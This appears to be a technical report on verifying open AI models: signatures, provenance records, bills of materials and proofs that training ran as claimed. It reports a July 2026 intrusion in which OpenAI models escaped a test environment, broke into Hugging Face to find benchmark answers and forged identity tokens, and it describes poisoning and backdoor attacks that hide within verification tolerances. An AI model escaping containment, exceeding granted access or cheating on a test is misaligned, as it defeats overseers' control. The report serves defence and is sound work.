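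Sentry's most quoted result, a speed-up of 269 times over a CPU, is for GPT2-XL with SHA-3, a newer hash function. With SHA-256, the example that Maruseac and colleagues give for OMS, the gain on the same GPU was smaller, at most about 30 times, because modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256. An A100, a data-centre GPU, reached 52 times. The CPU version also hashed each model in sequence, even though the machine had 64 cores. OMS already allows a program to hash files or chunks in parallel, and doing so on the CPU would remove some of the GPU's advantage.

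Besides being fast, Sentry hashes the weights after they reach the GPU's memory, whereas a check on disk leaves a short interval before loading in which someone could still swap the file. Its most memory-efficient version needed only 54 extra megabytes for GPT2-XL. Another version records a digest for each layer, so an auditor could confirm that a fine-tuner had left certain layers unchanged as promised.

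Sentry supports only NVIDIA GPUs, and the largest model in the tests, GPT2-XL, is tiny by current standards. The signer and the user also have to agree on the tree and its block size, because a Merkle root differs from the plain SHA-256 digest of the same weights. Even so, the results strongly suggest that checking models is fast enough to be practical.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Requiring a signature from a known publisher stops a dishonest hub from passing off altered weights. It also stops anyone who intercepts the download or gets access to the user's disk before the check. CoSAI writes that signing means this risk from distributors "is completely eliminated", which is nearly right for the files themselves. But a hub could still serve an old version with a known fault, and its signature would be valid, because a signature on a manifest doesn't show whether a newer one exists.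 The user also needs to find out from the publisher which version to expect.

Signatures help much less when the problem starts with the publisher. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, list several supply-chain risks for open models: an attacker may replace a model with malware, or a publisher may train one with a vulnerable version of a framework, or on restricted or poisoned data. Only the replacement changes finished files. For the other risks, Meiklejohn and colleagues examine ways for publishers to prove properties of their datasets, which takes more than a signature on the weights.

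In 2020, customers of SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software, learned that a routine update had installed a backdoor in their networks. Intruders had broken into the system that built the software and inserted their code there. SolarWinds then signed the finished update as usual, so customers who checked the signature found nothing wrong. The intruders didn't need the signing key, although CoSAI cites the case as an example of a leaked one.

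The two problems have different remedies. Short-lived certificates reduce the harm from a leaked key, but they would not have protected SolarWinds' customers, because the company's own release process would have requested the certificate and signed the bad update with it. Similarly, if a storage administrator had replaced a checkpoint, the training team would sign the replacement. Signing each checkpoint as the training job writes it would help, if the next stage checks the signature before continuing.

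An attacker can use a lookalike account to impersonate a publisher without a stolen key or a break-in. The Open-OSS/privacy-filter repository, which imitated an OpenAI release, could have carried a valid signature from Open-OSS. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that signing means "no more guessing" whether a model came from Meta or a spoofed account. This is true only for users who know which identity Meta signs with and check that the signature matches it. A hub that displayed a green "signed" label on every validly signed model could make an impostor more credible.

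### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the largest model hub, is a useful test of what signing is worth because the intruders got deep inside. The intruders were OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, that had escaped from a restricted test environment and were searching Hugging Face's datasets for the answers to a hacking benchmark. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack to 9–13 July.

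Nobody has found a hosted model that the intruders altered. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering on the hub and verified that its published packages and container images (bundles of software ready to run) were clean. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported the same finding. The intruders' behaviour supports it. Forlini quotes a Hugging Face engineer who said that the agent made every destructive call to the cloud service in a mode that only simulates the action.

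The agent that broke into Hugging Face did have the means to do harm, however. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes the attack in detail. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agent gained permission to write to source code and opened a proposed code change to probe the automated build system. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, accepts that no unauthorised code or package went out, but calls these "bounded findings", since finding no bad package doesn't mean that nobody could have written one. The hosted models were most likely untouched, but the public evidence for this comes almost entirely from Hugging Face's examination of its own systems.

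If a publisher had signed a model before 9 July with a key kept outside Hugging Face, anyone could have downloaded the model on 14 July and checked its signature. A valid signature would have ruled out tampering with that model, whatever the intruders had done to Hugging Face's logs.

It would have mattered who signed the models. noze reports that the intruders also recovered a private key that Hugging Face's systems used to sign identity tokens, and from then on produced valid tokens of their own. They used these to move between internal systems, and nothing suggests that they could have used them to sign a model in a publisher's name. But under some proposals, the hub would sign each upload on the publisher's behalf, using an identity that the hub itself confirms. An intruder with the equivalent key at such a hub might obtain genuine certificates in any publisher's name. The false signatures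 would appear in Sigstore's public log, so a publisher monitoring the log could catch them, but users' signature checks would still succeed.

Signing wouldn't have kept the intruders out, since whoever uploads a malicious dataset can sign it too.

### Who signs models now

NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing its models. It has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog with OMS since March 2025, according to the Coalition's paper, which a member of NVIDIA's security staff helped edit. The paper describes the change as "seamless" but doesn't report how many customers check the signatures.

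OpenSSF lists Kaggle, Google's site for data scientists, with NGC as a major hub that has integrated OMS, but also describes the work there as an experiment and a prototype. Publishers upload models as before, and the hub obtains a Sigstore certificate in the uploader's name, signs the files and displays the result. Users can also check the signature themselves. Few volunteers are likely to learn a signing tool, so this may be the only approach that reaches most small publishers. However, it depends on the hub's own security, which is a concern after the July intrusion.

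Hugging Face matters most because it is the largest hub. Sigstore's developers designed their software so that Hugging Face could build it in, but OpenSSF doesn't name Hugging Face among the hubs that have done so. Hugging Face's model pages can show a checksum (a digest) for each file if the publisher supplies one, but Gan and Ghodsi point out that users have no certain way to verify it. The repairs Hugging Face announced after the intrusion included new credentials, stricter controls on its clusters and faster alerts, but not model signatures. Publishers can add an OMS bundle to their own Hugging Face repositories, but users have to find it and run the check themselves.

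NVIDIA's agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion has not changed this. The purchase hasn't closed, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that it still needed regulatory clearance. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a US Justice Department inquiry into whether the deal would give NVIDIA control of a key distribution point for AI. NVIDIA promises to keep the platform open and says it can help improve reliability and safety, but its announcement doesn't mention signing.

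NVIDIA could plausibly bring its NGC practice to Hugging Face, and no other owner would be better prepared to do so. It is also the largest contributor of open models to the site, with more than 500. As owner, NVIDIA would both run the hub and publish many of its models, and it would also control the identities behind the signatures if it copied Kaggle's design. Publishers who compete with NVIDIA would therefore have a good reason to sign with their own keys.

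A company that refused every unsigned model would currently lose access to much of what people share on Hugging Face, so most users presumably accept unsigned files. This weakens the protection even for signed models, because an attacker can leave the signature out. A framework could begin with a narrower rule, under which publishers state publicly that they sign all their releases and users reject any unsigned file in those publishers' names. It would also have to require a record of which identity the user accepted and when they checked the signature, or an auditor would have nothing to inspect.

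### How long a signature has to last

A certificate may expire within minutes, but people can rely on the signature for as long as they use the model. They may need it even longer if an investigator has to establish which version a company was running several years earlier.

Sentry signs with ECDSA, a widely used scheme that Sigstore can also use. A large enough quantum computer could break ECDSA by working out a private key from the public one. A forger with such a computer could take a publisher's public key from an old bundle, recover the private key and sign a manifest for altered weights. Sigstore's log would make this harder, but only while its operators' own signatures were safe from the same attack.

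Quantum computers threaten the digests much less than the signatures. The best known quantum method for finding a second file with a given SHA-256 digest would need around 2¹²⁸ steps. A publisher can therefore keep an old manifest and sign it again with a quantum-resistant scheme, ideally after rechecking the files. The publisher has to do this, and users' software has to stop accepting the old scheme, before anyone can forge the old signatures.

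The main American standard for quantum-resistant signatures, ML-DSA, relies on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST published the standard in August 2024 as FIPS 204.

NIST also plans to retire the older schemes. Its draft transition plan, IR 8547, proposes disallowing ECDSA after 2035, so a publisher who signs a model with ECDSA today should expect to sign it again if people still use it then.

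Model publishers are unusually well placed to adopt quantum-resistant signatures as a precaution. These signatures are larger than ECDSA's, which take up 64 bytes in a common version. An ML-DSA signature takes a few kilobytes. SLH-DSA, another NIST standard, relies only on hash functions and would survive a break in the lattice cryptography behind ML-DSA, but its signatures start at nearly eight kilobytes and are slow to make. The extra size and time would burden a website that signs thousands of messages a second, but they are trivial for a publisher who signs a 16-gigabyte model once. A publisher could issue two signatures on the same manifest, one of each kind, and ask users to check both. OMS leaves the choice of key system open, which should make the change easier, but publishers who rely on the public Sigstore service also need its certificate authority and log to switch.

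## Recording how a model was made

A signature covers only the finished files. The company in the running example might know for certain that it has DeepSeek's weights and still not know which version of Llama DeepSeek started from or what text DeepSeek used for training. Only the people who ran the training know that, so they have to record it, which they can do in a signed attestation or an AI bill of materials (AIBOM).

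### Claims with a name attached

CoSAI bases its advice on the "claimant model", in which a publisher signs claims about its model and each user decides whose claims to believe. Nobody has to prove a claim first, but if one turns out to be false, users can stop trusting the signer. CoSAI favors this arrangement because users can change their own rules quickly after an attack.

There are three types of claim, and CoSAI attaches the claimant's name to each:

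- Integrity: model X has this digest, as attested by identity A.
- Provenance: process P produced model X from inputs I, as attested by identity A.
- General property: model X has property P, as attested by identity A.

An OMS signature is an integrity claim. Ordinary software already uses the first two types of claim. CoSAI added the third because users can't work out how a model behaves by reading its weights, so a signed test score is useful to them. The claim doesn't have to come from the publisher. For example, an outside laboratory could test DeepSeek's model and sign the result.

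CoSAI also describes three levels of maturity. At level 1, a publisher treats the model as an opaque file and signs it. At level 2, signatures also link each model to the models it came from. At level 3, publishers add structured statements about training, properties and compliance, and users' systems check these statements automatically. OMS mostly supports level 1 so far. When CoSAI wrote in September 2025, OpenSSF was still aiming to add support for signed provenance in later releases of its signing library.

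Level 2 depends on everyone in the chain signing. If bartowski signed a statement linking the 4-bit copy to DeepSeek's weights, but DeepSeek had signed nothing about Llama, the company could trace its file back only one step. CoSAI expects such partly signed chains to be common and advises users' systems to do whatever partial checks they can.

### The record of a software build

Publishers can make provenance claims in an existing format, the in-toto statement, which OMS uses for its manifest. A statement has a subject, which gives the digest of the file or model it describes, and a predicate, which contains the claim. SLSA defines a predicate for software builds.

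The first half of that predicate describes the build by its type, the settings someone chose for it, and the input files with their digests. The second half identifies the builder, the platform that ran the build, and can give the start and finish times. Under SLSA, users should check the chosen settings against what they expected, because an attacker could have chosen them. SLSA treats the builder as trusted, including its hardware and the people who run the service.

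A build service can compile a program from public source code and sign a record of the build. A user then checks that the digest in the record matches the download, that the expected service signed the record, and that the source is the official repository. SLSA gives the example of The Great Suspender, a browser extension. An attacker published a version that wasn't built from the expected source code, and a record from an honest build service would have exposed the mismatch.

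SLSA currently grades builds from level 1 to level 3. The higher levels set stricter security requirements for the build platform, which make it harder for intruders like those at SolarWinds to take over a build system and forge its records. But a grade covers only one artifact, not its dependencies, and SLSA doesn't address publishers who deliberately produce malicious software.

### Where training breaks the pattern

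*SLSA for Models*, a proof of concept, generates these records for models trained on GitHub Actions and Google Cloud. This works well if one scripted job trains the whole model, but large models are rarely trained that way. Google described several of the difficulties in 2024.

People often clean, copy and extend datasets without giving them a new version number, so a dataset's name doesn't identify what the model learned from. Training is often a series of improvised steps across several systems, with no central configuration that lists them all. Runs are also so expensive that many training libraries let engineers add data or code partway through, so a list of inputs made at the start can be wrong by the end. Google found the higher SLSA levels particularly difficult to reach because the specialised hardware is hard to isolate from outside influence.

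If a developer loses the record of a software build, they can often run the build again and make a new one. Training doesn't repeat exactly, so Cesarano and Monperrus call the original record "the only authoritative account" of how a model came to be. Somebody has to collect it during the run, and Google describes three ways to do so:

- The software libraries that load data and save checkpoints can log each use. This misses anything that engineers read or write by another route.
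- Storage systems already log every file access, and a program can search those logs afterwards. It is often hard to tell which model a given access was for.
- A sandbox can block every file that isn't on a declared list and record the rest. This is the most complete method, but every team has to agree to work inside it.

Cesarano and Monperrus also argue that in-toto and SLSA can't represent models with several parents, such as a merged model. This seems overstated, since SLSA's list of input files can be any length and could include all five parents of a five-model merge. But SLSA lacks a standard way to record each input's role, for example whether a model was the starting point or the "teacher" whose answers the new model imitated. It also doesn't provide for recording decisions such as lowering a safety threshold, which can determine which candidate model a company releases.

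C2PA, a standard mostly used to track the origin of photographs and video, is more explicit about fine-tuning. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* gives a fine-tuned model two "ingredients", the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. A LoRA adapter has the same two, because it only works with the base model it was made for. Each intermediate checkpoint can have its own record, with the previous checkpoint and the training data as ingredients. Someone who builds on a checkpoint can then show which one their version came from.

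### An attestation for the fine-tune

An attestation for DeepSeek's fine-tune of Llama could look like this in SLSA's format. The values are invented, the digests are shortened, and a real record would use web addresses for some of the identifiers.

```
{
  "subject": [
    {"name": "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B",
     "digest": {"sha256": "c41e..."}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance, version 1",
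  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "supervised fine-tuning",
      "externalParameters": {
        "mixture": {"r1-reasoning": 0.75, "r1-general": 0.25},
        "passesOverData": 2,
        "learningRate": 0.00001,
        "randomSeed": 17
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        {"name": "Llama base model", "digest": {"sha256": "7d09..."}},
        {"name": "r1-reasoning",     "digest": {"sha256": "e2b6..."}},
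        {"name": "r1-general",       "digest": {"sha256": "90fa..."}},
        {"name": "training code",    "digest": {"gitCommit": "3ac8..."}},
        {"name": "container image",  "digest": {"sha256": "58d1..."}}
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": {"id": "training-cluster-2"},
      "metadata": {
        "startedOn":  "2025-01-10T08:00:00Z",
        "finishedOn": "2025-01-12T19:30:00Z"
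      }
    }
  }
}
```

The subject is the finished model. Because the model consists of several files, CoSAI suggests computing one root digest from the manifest so that other documents can refer to the whole model. The container image is the software environment in which the training ran, including the libraries. If someone later finds a flaw in one of those libraries, a user can check whether the model is affected.

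The record has to include the mixture because the digests don't capture it. An engineer who swapped proportions of 75% and 25% would get a different model from the same files. C2PA warns that an attacker can poison a model by changing the order of its training data. Recording the random seed partly addresses this if the training code uses the seed to shuffle the examples.

The company could confirm which Llama model DeepSeek started from by comparing the base model's digest with one that Meta had signed. It couldn't check the dataset digests if DeepSeek kept the data private. Those digests would still be useful because they commit DeepSeek to particular datasets, so an auditor who got access to the data years later could tell whether it was the same data.

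A test result is a general property claim, so it goes into a separate statement about the same model:

```
{
  "subject": [
    {"name": "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B",
     "digest": {"sha256": "c41e..."}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "evaluation result",
  "predicate": {
    "test": {"name": "coding tasks", "digest": {"sha256": "b7f3..."}},
    "score": 0.61
  }
}
```

Keeping the statements apart lets different people sign them at different times. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a discussion of the OMS software, the developer ralphbean argues that the model's own signature shouldn't cover the other attestations. If it covered a file that collects them, adding a security scan a year after release would break the signature. But an attacker could then delete an unfavourable attestation without breaking any signature. Users therefore have to decide which attestations they require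 and reject any model that lacks them.

### From the training data to the answer

A more ambitious proposal, *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), would link these records into one chain. It defines signed records for the training data, the weights, any quantized copy, the deployed system and every answer the model gives. Each record contains the digest of the previous one, so a user could in principle trace an answer back to the training data.

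Sharif would hash every document in the training data separately and combine the digests in a Merkle tree. The publisher could then prove that a particular document was included without revealing the others. A company worried about illegal images from LAION-5B would mainly want proof that they were absent, which is harder to provide. Because the tree isn't sorted, the publisher would have to disclose the digest of every document.

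The record for a quantized copy would help with files like bartowski's. It lists the conversion tool, the source weights and the rounding error for each layer, on the theory that an unusually large error may mean somebody altered that layer. This could catch a crude change, but probably not the attack in *Mind the Gap*, in which an untampered conversion with ordinary rounding produces the malicious behaviour.

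Sharif submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and this one has no official standing, but it is a useful sketch of a complete chain. This version is from March 2026 and was due to expire on 2 October.

### The bill of materials

An attestation describes one event or property, while an AIBOM is an inventory. AIBOMs grew out of the software bill of materials, which companies use to find which of their products contain a faulty library. SLSA compares a bill of materials to the ingredients label on food, and its own rules to the hygiene standards that make the label believable.

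The two main formats for recording how a model was made are CycloneDX and SPDX. In CycloneDX, a model is a component with a name, version, supplier, licence and digests. A "model card" section adds the architecture, datasets, test results, known limitations and ethical considerations, and a "pedigree" field can list the models this one came from. SPDX, an international standard, has fields for training settings, safety risks, energy use and sensitive personal data. It can link a model to a dataset with a "trained on" relationship.

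Neither format guarantees that anyone has signed the file. C2PA points out that SPDX 2.3 files are unsigned, so an attacker can edit the contents, including the checksums. A publisher can fix this by putting the AIBOM inside an in-toto statement and signing the statement.

Few formats help if publishers leave the fields empty. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, July 2026) tested how much of an AIBOM a program could fill in from what Hugging Face repositories disclose. The study covered the 97,940 of 2,942,466 public models that had more than 100 downloads. It ran OWASP's AIBOM generator on each, which reads the repository, writes a CycloneDX file and scores that file out of 100.

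The generator divides the fields into five categories. It multiplies the share of fields present in each category by that category's points, adds up the results, and takes off 5 to 25% if too many important fields are missing.

| Category | Points available | Average share of fields present |
|---|---|---|
| Required structure | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% |
| Name, version and licence | 20 | 82% |
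| Model card | 30 | 20% |
| External links | 10 | 68% |

The average score was 54.31, and no model scored above 68.7. The files recorded a licence for 73% of models, at least one dataset for 39%, technical limitations for 17% and a safety assessment for 10%. Almost every file had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

The scores overstate the quality of the records. The generator creates the required structure itself, so every publisher gets those 20 points automatically, and the lowest score in the sample was 46.6. However, some of the zeros probably understate what publishers disclosed. The study found no model with a stated intended use, although many model cards discuss this in ordinary prose. The generator probably doesn't extract it, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's limitations may affect which fields appear.

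A more serious problem is that the score leaves out the base model and a digest of the weights, even though the fields in the study include the size of the tokenizer's vocabulary. A large share of the 269 models that tied for the top score were GGUF files, mostly quantized copies of well-known models. Liu and Tsai found little recorded about such conversions, so a quantized copy can probably get the best score on Hugging Face even though its users have no way to repeat the quantization.

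Better tools would fill some of these gaps, but publishers leave others on purpose. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a data licence may forbid disclosure, that training methods may be trade secrets, and that naming a dataset may lead to a lawsuit. They expect regulators or customers will have to insist on some disclosures.

### A gate that reads the records

Records are most useful if a program acts on them. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a "promotion gate", a checkpoint that every model must pass before a company trains it further or puts it into service. Publishers would supply claims about training, such as the data, code and environment used, as signed in-toto attestations. Claims about the release, such as the file format, scan results and required permissions, would go in a CycloneDX file.

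The gate first checks the file format, then verifies any signatures and attestations, and scans the files for hostile code. It then allows the model, blocks it or puts it in quarantine, and writes a record of its reasons. With good records, a company could have the gate enforce rules such as these:

- Accept provenance records only from listed training platforms.
- Reject file formats that can run code when someone loads them, such as Python's pickle.
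- Hold any model whose training software had a known vulnerability.
- Require a minimum test score, signed by someone other than the publisher.
- Accept only models whose listed datasets are all on an approved list.

A rule that rejected any model trained on LAION-5B would be easy to defeat, since a publisher could omit LAION-5B from the record. Under SLSA's principle for optional fields, deleting information should never turn a refusal into an acceptance, so a model with no listed datasets should fail the approved-list rule. But a publisher could list two approved datasets and leave out a third that isn't approved. Even at level 3, SLSA requires only a best effort to list every input.

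Tan and colleagues describe a case in which a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code. The gate inspects the embedded scripts, quarantines the model and lists what is missing, such as a signature or a safer format. The company may then load the model in a sandbox. If the model tries to contact an outside server, the gate blocks it.

The 4-bit file in the running example would do better on format, because GGUF isn't designed to run code on loading. If it came without a signature or a record of the conversion, it would still go into quarantine, and a person would have to decide whether to approve it. Most of what the company might want from Hugging Face would also be quarantined, and staff facing a long queue of harmless models are likely to start approving them without much thought. Tan and colleagues plan to measure false alarms and how many exceptions people make,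 but they have published only the design so far. They also accept that the gate can't reliably detect a subtle backdoor.

### Why the record has to be early

CoSAI advises publishers to sign at the end of training and again at publication. Suppose a training run ends on Monday, but the release team first signs the model on Friday. Between those days, an employee with access to the storage replaces the weights. The release team then writes an accurate account of Monday's run and attaches it to the digest of the replacement. If the training job had signed the digest of the original weights on Monday, the release team could have compared it with Friday's digest and found the change.

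Someone can tamper with a model during training, so a record that starts afterward may miss it. In October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who, it said, had "maliciously interfered" with model training, as Fortune (2024) reported. It later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024).

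ByteDance says an intern tampered with its code in June and July 2024 because of a grievance over how resources were allocated, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The company says the tampering affected a research project but no official products. People Matters repeats more detailed but unconfirmed allegations from other media that the intern altered colleagues' weights, planted a backdoor in checkpoints, and used what he heard at troubleshooting meetings to refine his sabotage.

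According to ByteDance, the tampering happened during training, so a single signature at the end would have covered models that were already damaged. If the training job had signed and checked each checkpoint, it would have caught altered weights, but not altered training code, because it would have signed whatever that code produced. To catch altered code, somebody has to compare the code commit in the record with the version that reviewers approved. Google requires more than one person to review and approve code before it can run on its production systems, partly to deal with insiders.

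### A signed record can be false

The signature on any of these records shows who made a claim and that nobody has changed it since, but the claim may have been false from the start. An older version of the SLSA format states that "there is no option but to trust the builder." An attacker who controls the training cluster can poison a run and still get a valid attestation for it. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that SLSA and in-toto only replace the need to trust the model with the need to trust whoever signs for it.

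In the sample attestation, DeepSeek could have trained on a third dataset and left it out, and every digest would still match. Sharif's sample record lists all 15 million training documents as licensed and none as flagged in screening for poisoned data. A publisher could sign both claims without checking either. Signing doesn't catch honest mistakes either. C2PA's sample record gives the same digest for a model's structure, weights and training data. The repeated digests are presumably placeholders, but a signing program would have accepted them.

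CoSAI answers that users will stop trusting a publisher who lies. The risk of losing that trust gives a company like NVIDIA a strong reason to be careful. It has much less effect on an anonymous uploader, who can open a new account, and it has no effect until somebody discovers the lie. CoSAI also claims that signing makes publishers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" when something fails. Signing seems more likely to expose them to such claims, since a signed false statement would be good evidence against whoever signed it.

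A sceptical user also cannot check an AIBOM by retraining the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* argues that a trusted system would instead have to record and certify each training step as it happens.

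## Proving that a training record is true

Training can be certified step by step because rerunning a short stretch gives almost exactly the same result, even though rerunning the whole process doesn't. Someone who doubts a publisher's record can rerun a sample of the steps, ask for a mathematical proof of them, or rely on a chip that signs a statement identifying the program it ran.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) sets out the claim to be checked. The client knows the digest of the starting weights θ₀, the dataset and the training settings, and wants to verify that T steps of training on that dataset with those settings turned θ₀ into the final weights θ_T. In the running example, θ₀ is Meta's Llama and θ_T is DeepSeek's model. At each step, the training program runs the model on a batch of examples and computes the gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight to reduce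 the error. It then moves the weights slightly:

θₜ₊₁ = update(θₜ, batchₜ).

### Rerunning part of the training

Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021. The trainer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and records which examples went into each batch. A verifier picks two checkpoints, loads the first, repeats the training steps between them on the same batches and compares the result with the second.

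Rounding differences keep the two from matching exactly, so the verifier has to allow a tolerance, δ. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, set δ by rerunning segments of a training run of their own. They accept a segment if

‖θ′ − θ_end‖ / ‖θ_end − θ_start‖ ≤ δ,

where θ′ is the verifier's result and the other two are the trainer's checkpoints.

The trainer has to publish a digest of the checkpoints before learning which segments the verifier will pick. If a share s of the segments is fake and the verifier draws k at random, the chance of catching a fake is at least 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. With 10% fake, 44 draws give a 99% chance. With 1% fake, 44 draws give only 36%, and reaching 99% takes 459. Sampling is therefore good at catching a trainer who skipped much of the work, but it can easily miss one who altered a few steps.

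Nguyen and colleagues cite two later papers showing that an attacker can fool proof-of-learning by building a log that passes the check with less work than honest training. The tolerance makes this possible. If the verifier accepts any result within a fixed distance of the claimed checkpoint, someone who has copied a finished model could invent checkpoints so close together that almost any small step from one lands within that distance of the next. Nguyen and colleagues divide by the distance moved, which should stop this particular trick.

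An attacker can also run the real training and hide a small change within the tolerance. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding a second gradient that pushed the model toward wrong answers chosen in advance, as strongly as the check would allow. On Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion weights, the attack never worked when the verifier compared weights after every step. With 100 steps between checkpoints it succeeded for 13% of the targets, and with 2,000 steps for all of them. Rounding differences build up over a longer segment, so the verifier needs a looser tolerance, which leaves more room for the attack. Su and colleagues chose targets on which the model was already close to changing its answer, so these rates are probably higher than for arbitrary targets. In a similar attack on the same model, ordinary accuracy changed by less than 0.03 percentage points,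 so a benchmark would not have exposed it.

Saving a checkpoint after every step would keep the tolerance tight, but it takes a lot of storage. For a million steps of training on a single layer of Qwen3-4B, Su and colleagues put the storage at 90.6 tebibytes, compared with 46.5 gibibytes for a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. Their method keeps the longer interval but compares gradients instead of weights, and examines the full distribution of differences so that averaging can't hide a large change to a few weights. None of the attacks they tried evaded it. They estimate that the checking adds 14.3% to the computation if a committee of five reruns 5% of the segments.

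This saving depends partly on a financial penalty. With 5% of segments checked, a trainer who cheats in only one has a 95% chance of escaping detection. Su and colleagues therefore require a deposit, about $493 in their example, which the trainer loses if caught. That may be enough to stop a cloud provider from skipping work to save money, but it would have to be far larger to deter someone who wanted a backdoor in a bank's model.

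Su and colleagues trained only a small part of Qwen3-4B, whereas Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, tested reruns while training whole models with up to 2 billion weights. Their software records a small fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, along with a hash of the data, and reruns about 1% of the updates during training. The fingerprint after one update must match the fingerprint before the next, which makes it hard to swap the weights in between. For a model with 2 billion weights split across two GPUs, these checks added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. The system performs best in split set-ups like this one, because it can copy data while the GPUs are exchanging results. The timings cover 100 million tokens (word fragments), a small part of a normal training run for a model that size.

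Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection when a trainer secretly adds, removes or replaces enough data for effective poisoning. However, they spread the altered data evenly across the run, so it touched many updates. At a 1% sampling rate, a trainer who confined the changes to ten updates would escape the reruns about 90% of the time. The fast version of their system also relies on a deliberately obscured program running on the trainer's own machine, and they assume the trainer can't forge or modify it. A motivated enough trainer with full control of the machine might do so.

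Nguyen and colleagues found that checking training statistics for oddities, which takes less computation than rerunning, fails against a careful forger. None of the detectors they tried rated faked runs that replayed genuine gradient statistics as more anomalous than honest ones. Only rerunning caught the fakes, and it took under 1.5 seconds per submission. However, the models were tiny, with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, and the full method, in which the verifier also trains a reference model, took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining.

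Rerunning would help detect the kind of sabotage that ByteDance accused its intern of. If someone secretly changed the training code, a verifier who reran an affected segment with the approved code would get different weights. But the verifier needs the data and the checkpoints, which DeepSeek is unlikely to give to every company that downloads its model.

### Proving the steps without showing the data

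A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, so it suits a publisher with private data. The publisher first makes a cryptographic commitment to the dataset, the starting weights and the final weights. The commitment hides them but prevents the publisher from changing them later. *ZKBoost* (2026) applies this idea to decision trees. It requires that anyone who can produce a valid proof must know a dataset from which the stated algorithm produces the committed model.

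For a neural network, the proof has to cover every update. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), this means covering the forward pass through the model, the backward pass that computes the gradient, and the resulting change to the weights.

Most of this work is matrix multiplication, and the verifier can check a product without redoing it. In *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the prover encodes each matrix as a polynomial, so a wrong product becomes a false equation between polynomials. The verifier tests the equation at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d in one variable can agree at no more than d points, and the verifier picks from about 2²⁵⁴ numbers, so a wrong product has almost no chance of passing. For functions in a language model that don't reduce to adding and multiplying, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a public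 table of correct values.

Such systems work with whole numbers, which computers can add in any order without rounding differences. The verifier therefore doesn't need a tolerance that an attacker could exploit. The drawback is that the proof covers a whole-number version of the training, which differs slightly from how developers normally train.

A training run may have thousands of updates, and checking a separate proof for each would be tedious. In Kaizen, a system from 2024, each new proof covers both the current update and the validity of the previous proof, as *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) explains. The user then checks only the last proof.

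Early work used very small models. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023) defined the problem and presented a system that handled logistic regression, a simple statistical model. *zkDL* (2023) proved each update to a model with ten million weights in under a second. Kaizen took about 15 minutes per update on an image classifier of similar size, though that classifier probably needs far more arithmetic per weight.

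In 2025, Liao and colleagues raised the maximum to 13 billion weights by proving LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small adapter. For their slowest model, one update on a single example took 249 seconds for the proof and 554 for the commitments, about 13 minutes in all. Verification took under four seconds. They timed only single updates, but at that rate a run of 10,000 updates would take one GPU about 93 days. Using more GPUs would shorten the wait but not reduce the total GPU time, and fine-tuning every weight would presumably take more.

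*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports only 17 to 31 seconds per LoRA update and a final proof that takes under 0.2 seconds to check. If another group confirms these figures, fine-tuning proofs could soon be practical for small jobs. But long stretches of the paper cover unrelated subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing, so its figures deserve more caution than Liao's.

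Proving the full training of a large model from scratch is still impractical. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) call such a proof "prohibitively expensive" for language models and instead prove a model's test score. The publisher commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses test questions, and the publisher proves how the committed model scores on them. They estimate that this takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, based on adding up the times for separate operations. The proof would give users better evidence for a signed test score, since the publisher can't tune the model to questions it hasn't seen, but it doesn't show where the weights came from.

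Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang are more optimistic. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, they argue that governments need such a method because rules based on training compute currently depend on companies' own reports. They have not yet shown that their design can work at the scale of frontier training.

### Hardware that signs what it ran

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. When a program starts there, the processor computes the program's digest and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A training program could add digests of its starting weights, data and each checkpoint to this signed record. A user would then have the chip's signature on the record as well as the publisher's.

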